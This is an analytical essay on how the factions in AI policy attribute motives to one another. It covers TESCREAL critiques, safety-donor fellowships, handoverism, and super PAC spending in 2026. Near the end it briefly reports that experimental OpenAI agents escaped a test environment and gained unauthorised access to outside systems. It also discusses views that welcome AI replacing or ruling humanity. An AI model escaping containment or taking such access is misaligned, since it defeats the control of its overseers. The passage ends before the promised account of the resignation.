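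The left-wing futurists James Hughes, who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh objected early, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (June 2023). They argued that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets, and they called it a left-wing conspiracy theory. They were still arguing against it in 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Their own politics support part of their case by showing that people can be interested in transforming humanity without sharing the views of Silicon Valley billionaires. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair to an argument about shared ideas and overlapping membership, neither of which requires a secret plan.

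### From the bundle to the people in it

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a more detailed reply by Brennan, appeared in 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. It grants that the TESCREAL concept helps outsiders follow some strange debates. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting.

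Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without being interested in transhumanism or space.

People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. Brennan points out that people who fear advanced AI generally expect it well before 2100. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone in 30 years has enough reason to worry for the sake of people alive today.

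Torres had made a much stronger claim for the bundle in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023), writing that little of what was happening in AI made sense without it. The article used TESCREAL to explain both the billions of dollars going into AI and the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. But an outlook shared by people who want to build AGI and people who want to stop can't explain why they disagree. Torres's answer, at the later event, was that accelerationists and "doomers" imagine the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. If that is right, estimates of that risk explain the warnings better than the ideology does, and other people can dispute those estimates without knowing where anyone's ideas came from. Torres, who rejects the whole bundle, also supports a moratorium on AI research, according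 to Brennan.

The argument from history to living people is weakest when applied to a named individual. Torres had defined a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. In May 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported that Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". Discussing a danger and citing a philosopher who has studied it does not make Bengio an extropian or reveal anything about his attitude to race or disability.

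The claim that prejudice is pervasive has a similar gap. Offensive quotations from prominent members are good evidence about those members. To find out whether such views are common, researchers would have to measure them across the membership and compare the result with another group, such as computer scientists in general. A collection of the most shocking statements can't show how common the views are, because it leaves out everyone who said nothing shocking.

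Not all critics of AI safety accept the argument either. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who in 2023 had questioned the priority given to extinction, called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" in a 2026 Religion News Service article and said it ignored strands of AI's history that didn't suit the story. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

Some of the replies make the same kind of unsupported inference they criticise. Brennan concludes that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress", based on articles in which Torres called for slowing or halting innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan concedes that Torres may have phrased those beliefs too strongly, but doesn't qualify the conclusion to match. A post on the EA Forum, *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to early and mid-20th-century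 arguments about determinism and Christian ideas of the millennium. Even if the post is right about those origins, they are no better a reason to dismiss Gebru and Torres than Huxley's presidency is to dismiss Bengio.

### Who pays for fellows in Washington

The claim about donors starts from firmer facts. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The LessWrong post *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* describes the foundation as the primary financial backer of AI safety and effective altruism.

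In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, said that an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

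The word "covertly" is doubtful. In a post that the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced, Horizon had announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work that summer in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* identified Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder and an early backer of OpenAI. Still, some people who take a fellow's advice may not know who paid for it.

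Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. But he said Horizon's people had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. So the two were close at the start, even if Horizon later chose its fellows independently. The AI researcher Deborah Raji made a version of the capture claim when she argued that the licensing system the foundation favoured would entrench a few large companies. Both comments appear in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*.

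Two months later Politico reported that technology companies were doing something similar. Microsoft, Google and others were helping to pay for AI experts in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) recorded that six fellows had joined the offices of five senators from both parties and the Senate Banking Committee.

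Industry groups have also paid for congressional staffers' travel. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) used official gift disclosures to track one non-profit's trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) described another trip, on which aides met companies that were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws.

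| Programme | Source of the money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowships, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | More than a dozen fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
| AAAS fellowships in AI, 2023–24 | Microsoft, Google and others, in part | Six scientists in Senate offices |
| Innovative Future Collective trips, 2025–26 | A non-profit whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz | Visits by congressional staff to companies including Meta, Amazon and Palantir |
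| ITI Institute trip, 2026 | A technology industry non-profit | A dozen congressional aides' visit to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and others |

Congress accepts this help partly because it lacks experts of its own. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that independent expertise on Capitol Hill would make legislators less dependent on industry briefings and fellows. Until legislators have that, much of the expertise they get will probably be paid for by someone with an interest in AI policy.

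### The same network seen from the right

Conservative outlets retold the Politico story with few new facts but blamed a different group. Lazzaro's summary described the foundation as belonging to Silicon Valley billionaires with ties to the leading AI companies. The Daily Caller News Foundation called it "left-wing", and the title of The New American's article described the network as having tentacles.

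In September 2026, as US officials began attacking effective altruism by name, Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published a more ambitious version of the claim. Its report, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), describes "a reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations find and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks. According to the report, the resulting fear strengthens demands for more evaluators and regulators. The report adds that investors in AI companies also support the institutions that assess those companies.

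The claim reflects a reasonable worry, since an organisation that exists to find dangers has a motive to find them. An organisation that depends on a company's goodwill also has a motive to play dangers down. Both motives are good reasons to ask evaluators to publish their methods and disclose their funders.

Much of the report relies on people's associations instead. One of its main examples is Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI in 2023 on grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI rules. Ovadya had been a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created an online dashboard that, according to the report, led to Americans being falsely labelled as Russian bots. He had also written for a journal linked to the National Endowment for Democracy, which the report accuses of promoting censorship. None of this is evidence of what Ovadya wants to do with AI.

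His 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board is more relevant because it contains his own proposals. They included delaying Donald Trump's posts by seven days and making some readers answer comprehension questions first. Anyone who dislikes such restrictions can fairly ask what he would recommend for chatbots, but his answer would have no bearing on whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

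The report treats METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the same way. It says that METR's head has argued for open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. An error in METR's tests would be a better reason to distrust them than its head's views on immigration.

Critics with very different politics and values also use the term TESCREAL to group these ideologies. In *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith*, Sammons (2026) wrote in a Catholic magazine that the movement amounts to a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism". Gebru and Torres had also compared the bundle to a religion, but their complaint was about racism and unaccountable power.

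### What the movement's own survey shows

Critics have claimed that effective altruism descends from eugenics and that it belongs to a left-wing censorship network. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite the community's 2024 survey of its members, which found that 70% leaned left, 68.8% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.4.

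The right is correct that most effective altruists lean left, although 30% did not describe themselves that way. But members' politics don't show that the movement's AI proposals are left-wing. The Washington Examiner noted that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree that export controls are an important way to limit the military risk from China's AI.

The survey partly supports the ethics researchers who call the AI safety side homogeneous, but it is a poor test of Gebru and Torres's claim about prejudice. Left-leaning people can hold discriminatory views, and a member's sex or skin colour doesn't show what they think about IQ. The figures also cover only people in effective altruism who chose to answer, not everyone who works on AI safety, so they would leave out a sceptical academic who signed the extinction statement.

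### What funding can and can't show

A grant is evidence of a network's reach. Without Open Philanthropy's money, Horizon would probably have placed fewer people in Washington, or none. Grants also affect who gets hired, and hiring people who already agree can by itself make a group look as if someone had told it what to think.

Suppose that 20% of qualified applicants for a fellowship already worry about extinction, and that the funder is four times as likely to choose a worried applicant as an unworried one. The formula for hostile posts reaching the other side works here too:

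0.2 × 4 ÷ (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Half of the fellows will be worried, although nobody has changed their mind or said anything insincere. A company programme with the opposite preference would end up with about 6%:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 4) ≈ 0.06.

A senator who meets only one set of funded fellows will get a badly distorted idea of what experts think. The senator can correct this by meeting others and by treating the number of funded experts on each side as weak evidence about the technology, though each fellow may still have a good argument.

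Funders also choose which views within a camp to support. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, says that many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigning because they could lose influence with AI companies. If she is right, they have limited public campaigning while funding other kinds of warnings about AI.

Funding does sometimes change what people believe, or at least what they are willing to say. A researcher whose next grant depends on a foundation may avoid asking whether the danger is exaggerated, and an economist who consults for an AI company may avoid asking whether it is understated, without either of them lying or even noticing.

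Donors did not invent the fear of extinction. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, two years before Facebook existed, so money Moskovitz made there can't have paid for it. Grants to a few organisations also don't easily explain the concern among academic AI researchers in the survey Scott Alexander cites. It is more plausible that donors turned an existing worry into a profession, with salaries and offices near Congress.

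Industry money can likewise give scepticism about extinction risk more influence in Washington without having created it. Yann LeCun and Andreessen had a financial stake when they dismissed the danger, but Melanie Mitchell and Emily Bender are sceptical without one.

The backgrounds of individual recipients can surprise both sides. Wagstaff (2026), a machine learning specialist who advised Senator Mark Kelly as an AAAS fellow, lists colleagues who had worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta. Another fellow came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group close to the AI safety camp. A critic who knew only that technology companies had helped fund the programme would have guessed that fellow's background wrongly.

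To tell whether money changed someone's position, a critic would need to know what the person thought before receiving it. If an aide who went to Austin later supports overriding state AI laws, the trip may be the reason, or the aide may have supported it all along. The aide's earlier memos and draft bills could help settle that, as could a comparison with similar aides who stayed in Washington. The same check applies to a Horizon fellow who arrives in a Senate office already worried about extinction.

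## What safety advocates assume about their opponents and about each other

People in AI safety often complain that critics invent motives for them, but they also attribute bad motives to accelerationists, company staff, sceptical scientists and AI ethics researchers, and increasingly to one another. Some of their accusations are partly right.

### Money and the case for speed

A safety advocate might say that OpenAI is selfishly gambling with everyone's lives. Plenty of people find that easy to believe because AI has made many of its builders rich. In a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that some people who want America to win an AI race against China have "a simple motivation: money".

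Some effective altruists who doubt the case for slowing down think that accusing AI developers of greed is misleading even when the developers are selfish. They argue that selfish people often do useful things while making a fortune, and that delay also risks lives, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could presumably also cure many diseases. Greed may also not be the advocates' real objection. Many longtermists would oppose OpenAI's plans even if it were a charity, because they give more weight to future generations than to the people whom an early AI might save. The accusation of greed hides this disagreement, which people could otherwise debate openly.

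The same critics suspect that most informed people, when pressed, want some mix of safety work and speed and differ only over the proportions. In public, though, people talk as if the choice were between full speed and a complete stop, and they attribute bad motives to those who want a slightly different mix. This is an impression, and the only figures available are weak evidence, since they come from an informal poll of effective altruists that drew 39 votes. In that poll, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI and 5% wanted a safe American lab to speed up. Most of the others wanted regulation or some kind of pause, but 26% wanted an immediate pause, which is hard to describe as a mix of safety work and speed.

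Greed is easiest to detect when speed and profit conflict. An investor probably believes in open development if they keep defending freely downloadable models that undercut their own companies, and probably doesn't if they stop when it becomes expensive.

### People who would accept a successor

Some critics also accuse accelerationists of being people who would welcome human extinction. A comment in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion among effective altruists, calls the founder's version of the philosophy "completely anti-human". The founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos.

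The movement's own account, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and use it up, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are products of this tendency. It also argues that markets find uses for a new technology better than officials can, so people should let the process run and try to speed it up. The notes add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

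In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a commenter calls it a smear to infer that e/acc would accept an AI that kills everyone. The commenter says Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a good reply to the claim that he wants people dead, but it doesn't address the worry that his philosophy gives humans no special protection, since conscious machines could fulfil its aims without us.

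In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Verdon recalls that he and his friends bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on others who "seek to control our lives".

A few people do welcome AI replacing humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. A researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* calls Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, a distinguished advocate of this outlook.

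Estimates vary of how many people would welcome humanity's disappearance. Vox says the view is not fringe, noting that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were at the symposium. But attending does not show agreement, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Dan Faggella, the organiser, told him he was in probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". An essay in the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls the view "a niche position" with some influential believers. No survey has settled the matter, but the usual public case for acceleration is that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, which is hard to reconcile with hoping that people will disappear.

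Critics can easily take an ambiguous remark as a wish for human extinction. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) opens with an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should survive, then answered "Yes" and added that he wanted technology to transform people's bodies and minds. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Marcus may well be right, but Musk didn't say what should happen to humanity afterwards. An interviewer could ask people who make such remarks whether a future with thriving AI and no humans would count as a success.

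### Safety advocates and the handover

Safety advocates now face a version of the same accusation. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many of them want a safe superintelligence so that they can merge with machines or upload their minds, and calls this outlook "pro-extinctionist". That stretches the word, because most people would not describe someone who chose to upload their mind as extinct. But *Why I am not a successionist*, written by someone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, also says that a large part of the safety community would accept humanity's replacement by a good enough AI.

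A more common view is that people should survive but eventually let a benevolent AI run things, which critics call "handoverism". On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against this view, which it described as common inside Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes the report and adds that an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied to Axios that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also warned against giving up control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Both men compete with Anthropic, so they had a stake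 in the story.

Axios had written about surrendering "some decision-making power". Amodei denied something more sweeping, so the report and the denial could both be accurate.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) relies on Amodei's essays and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The essays are fair evidence of Amodei's views, but the other leaders' statements are mainly evidence of their own. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing *Handing over humanity* (2026), so the figure is best read as a rough impression.

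Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, suggests that most company leaders know people don't want a handover, but talk vaguely about democracy because they have no better plan for what to do with a superintelligence. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone is hiding what they want. A company could answer both critics by publishing a plan for who could overrule a superintelligence, and how.

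### Scientists and their life's work

Safety advocates sometimes suspect that scientists dismiss the risk of extinction because they don't want to believe their life's work might kill everyone. Yann LeCun is an obvious target of this suspicion because he helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. But he gives technical reasons, arguing that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a dangerous machine would need, and that engineers can design more capable systems to pursue only the goals people give them.

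Schneier and Sanders accuse Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of exaggerating the danger out of pride in their work, the same motive that supposedly leads another scientist to deny it. Schneier and Sanders write that after years of defending their field against doubters, the two "appear deeply invested in the idea" that their creations can accomplish anything.

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award for the same line of research, so the effect of their life's work on their judgement can't by itself explain why they disagree. That explanation also fits Hinton badly, since he has said that part of him regrets his life's work. A scientist's predictions would be better evidence of bias than their biography. Suspecting bias becomes more reasonable if a scientist says in advance what AI will be unable to do, then keeps finding reasons to discount the results when AI does it. It also becomes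 more reasonable if the disasters a scientist predicts keep failing to happen.

### Ethics researchers and their standing

Some safety advocates think ethics researchers call extinction risk a distraction to defend their own standing, though probably without seeing it that way. These advocates find the claim strange if taken literally, since nobody complains that exposing police incompetence distracts from police corruption, and the same people usually campaign against both. But the complaint sounds natural to them when rivals campaign for the two causes. In their view, a government that acts on extinction risk implies that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky were right and people like Timnit Gebru were wrong, which gives Yudkowsky's side more credibility on other subjects too.

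This theory is itself a claim about motives, and it is hard to rebut because an ethics researcher who denies the motive could have it without noticing. Accepting the theory also means dismissing the literal claim too quickly, since newspapers and legislatures do have limited time for AI.

A simpler explanation is that people who call runaway AI a distraction consider it a fantasy. Similarly, a police reformer whom journalists kept asking about officers possessed by demons would probably call demons a distraction from corruption, without any thought of status.

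Defenders of the status theory reply that the reformer would be more tactful if the people worried about demons were allies, and might praise them for noticing that something was wrong with the police. Researchers could test this by showing ethics specialists the same warning about extinction, attributed to either a trade union or a Silicon Valley donor, and comparing the responses. A milder response to the union would support the theory but not prove it, since the specialists might just expect the union to propose better laws.

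Ethics researchers describe their motives differently. Gebru and her co-authors said that talk of extinction ignores people whom AI is already harming. Schneier and Sanders, who largely agree with them, add that many leaders in the field are women, people of colour or LGBTQ people who know first-hand what it is like to be harmed. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. If Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to give up shares in OpenAI is good evidence that he was sincere, losing a senior job over a warning should count as evidence that she was too.

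### Whether joining a company is betrayal

Many safety researchers work for companies that are racing to build the technology they fear. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, says that some people at these companies are "motivated by status incentives" and have talked themselves into believing they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. One reader listed ten possible biases, including a desire for wealth, a wish not to look weird in front of friends, and annoyance at people who make them feel bad. The reader thought wanting to feel important mattered more than money.

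A critic with ten biases to choose from can find one that fits almost anyone. A campaigner for a pause may also want to feel important, and may have friends who would find optimism weird.

Company staff describe their choice differently. One who spoke to Teslo expected AI to end up ruling humanity, and said this was not the preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. The reader who listed the biases had also talked to people who understood the argument that AI is likely to escape human control but didn't accept every step. They doubted, for instance, that AI would suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, or that it would care so little about people that it would leave them nothing. The reader thought they were sincere. Often both sides were right, because there was self-serving thinking but it had nothing to do with the argument under discussion.

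A critic could try to separate reasoning from rationalisation by comparing what people believed before they joined an AI company, while they held shares, and after they had left and sold them. Whether they sign public statements is weaker evidence. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that an employee of a leading company wanted to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence but feared the professional consequences. An OpenAI researcher named Boaz replied that no colleague would suffer for signing. He himself declined to sign because he thought a vaguely worded ban would drive development into secrecy.

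That exchange followed *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), which divides the field into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely. Camp B wants nobody to race. Both camps had signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, but the 2025 statement separated them, because Tegmark invited the head of every leading US company to sign it and none did. He says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines.

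Readers objected to the division on several grounds:

- A reader called Raemon agreed that the disagreement was real but feared that asking people to pick a side would harden it. Others recalled how climate change became a test of party loyalty in the United States.
- Some people want both a global agreement and safety work in case there isn't one. A relatively careful company, one reader added, shouldn't stop on its own. Another cited Open Philanthropy as a funder that supports both kinds of work.
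- A reader who leaned towards Camp A complained that Camp B had never explained how a worldwide ban would work while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* recasts the camps as two plans, one to stop the race and one to make superintelligence go well if the race continues. It argues that far more money goes to the second plan, so even people who have more hope in it could do more good by supporting the first. It also warns that Tegmark's question could push sincere company researchers closer to the colleagues who are rationalising.

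Others defended Tegmark. A reader called TsviBT said the group supposedly pursuing both plans was "fake", and that public positions contained so much "abject insincerity" that it made little sense to take them at face value. Anyone who assumes this can discount whatever company staff say, but TsviBT did name evidence that would count, such as what people argue for when a company or funder is making a decision.

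Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, explains why safety advocates can reach opposite verdicts on the same company. If making AI safe is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, a careful company at the frontier helps a great deal. If it is much harder, the company's care won't be enough. A researcher who joins Anthropic may therefore be acting on a different estimate of the difficulty rather than betraying the cause.

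Matthew Barnett left Epoch, a research group that studied AI trends and was partly funded by safety donors, and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called him a "sellout" and a "traitor". Her defenders said he was using research paid for by safety donors to speed AI up. Barnett denied this, saying that Mechanize had separate funding and would make no meaningful use of his earlier work. He had also argued publicly against slowing AI for more than two years, so he can hardly have betrayed a belief in slowing it. Whether he misused donor-funded research depends on the terms of the original grants and on how Mechanize uses Epoch's work.

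Mechanize does little to soften its image. Qureshi, summarising a podcast, gives "We're going to automate and replace all human labour" as an example of a tagline that wins status in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" is now the lowest-status label. Founders who advertise like this may sound more callous than they are. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett and his co-founders say they want to engage with critics who accuse them of destroying the world, but can find no single standard argument to answer.

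### Who is more hostile

Some people in AI safety believe the hostility between their field and AI ethics comes almost entirely from the ethics side. Effective altruists made this complaint in 2023, after the extinction statement. One of their examples was a tweet by Gebru that they read as calling the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found their movement, a eugenicist.

Not all of them thought the tweet was baseless. MacAskill has written that if a medical condition meant a child conceived now would have terrible migraines, the parent should wait a few weeks and have a different child. Most people would find that harmless, but some disability-rights philosophers consider such reasoning bigoted, and it meets some broad definitions of eugenics. The label is still misleading without that explanation, because most readers will imagine something far worse. Gebru may have thought she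 was describing MacAskill's views accurately, even though his supporters saw the tweet as abuse.

Safety advocates could be right about this quarrel but wrong that their own side is generally polite. Some of them have called people traitors, anti-human and fake, though mostly when writing about accelerationists and company staff. Every camp disproportionately sees its opponents' worst posts, so personal experience can't settle who started it or who is worse. It would be fairer to have outsiders rate random posts from each camp with the names removed.

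### Whether every faction wants power

Schneier and Sanders suspect every camp of seeking power. Their essay, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, divides the participants into "doomsayers", who fear extinction; "reformers", who work on present harms; and "warriors", who talk about China and national security. They call the debate "a contest about control and power".

The title claims more than the essay supports. Schneier and Sanders grant that the doomsayers "mean the words they use" and that some of the warriors have genuine security concerns. But they say they agree with the reformers, and they describe the reformers' motives more kindly. They treat the reformers' experience of discrimination as a source of insight but say that building AI has left Hinton and Bengio "invested", which is the same double standard that naive realists apply.

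The accusation of wanting power is in one sense true of all three factions, because anyone who wants a law wants enough power to get it passed. But it applies equally to a campaigner who wants to restrain companies and an executive who wants to run one without restraint. A more informative test would be whether people would accept the same rules if their opponents enforced them. Schneier and Sanders propose a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies, which would give considerable power to whoever led it.

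## Organised campaigns and the dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

Organisations can usually do more than individuals when they suspect an opponent's motives. A company can seek an opponent's emails in court, and a political fund can pay to advertise its suspicions to millions of voters. By autumn 2026, both sides of the AI regulation debate had well-funded groups, and each side accused the other of running a bought campaign.

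### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas for documents on non-profits that had criticised it. The company was in a court battle with Elon Musk and suspected that competitors had backed its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, received two subpoenas, one for Encode and one in his own name (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, learned of his when a roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Midas Project monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI.

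Calvin made the subpoenas public in October and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that they were a normal part of the Musk case. According to The Decoder, Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's leaders seemed to believe in a conspiracy backed by Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. In the same week, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* treated Kwon's and Sacks's comments together because both men alleged that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires.

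OpenAI had some reason to ask who funded Encode, since a group that takes sides in a lawsuit may have had help from one of the parties. A list of donors would have largely answered that question. But OpenAI also demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which would reveal a lot about its work even if Musk had never funded it. Calvin reportedly had none of the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Meta. Johnston pointed out that his group had criticised Musk's own AI company even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI.

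The non-profits are also attributing a motive to OpenAI, and the evidence for it is incomplete. American lawyers often ask for more documents than they need, and Kwon said it was standard to have a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena. OpenAI's lawyers could have done both without wanting to frighten anyone. The subpoenas did harm whatever the intention. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the case.

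### The money on each side

Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which technology investors and executives launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, so it can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million. A tracker run by Citation Needed shows that Andreessen gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. NOTUS lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the other early donors.

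Public First Action campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, and its network of super PACs formed in response to Leading the Future. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that a quarter of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days. The organisers attributed the rush to a backlash against the other side's spending. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the group $20 million earlier in the year.

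Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes a third group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back.

| Group | Aim | Known backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Fast AI development, lighter regulation | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity | $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent, by Citation Needed's count |
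| Public First Action and its affiliates | Stronger regulation and safeguards | Anthropic | More than $80 million raised by the end of June; its super PACs had spent $24.7 million by Citation Needed's count |
| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI agenda | David Sacks | No total known; it does not file the reports required of a super PAC |

These totals leave some money out. Leading the Future told reporters that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, a figure that included non-profit groups. One of them, Build American AI, runs advertisements and "grassroots" campaigns against stricter regulation. Neither it nor Public First Action has to name its donors.

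So each side can truthfully say that people with a financial stake in AI are funding the other. Anthropic's gift is the better evidence for Sacks's suspicion, because the company is paying to elect people who will regulate its own industry. But the gift doesn't show that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. The donors to Leading the Future have a more obvious interest, because they own AI companies and want them less restricted. They may also believe, as Andreessen has written, that regulation would cause deaths.

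The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI safety groups are a front for the Democrats. According to the Citation Needed tracker, the Public First network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

Some campaigning is less open than election spending. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and asked whether someone was paying them. In April Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Calvin became suspicious because the email already had a headline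 for an article that supposedly had not been written yet, and because "Chen" would only do a written interview, with loaded questions. Calvin passed the email to Johnston, who concluded that AI had probably produced it.

### The resignation and its rival explanations

AI safety was already in the news that summer. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to slow the automation of AI development.

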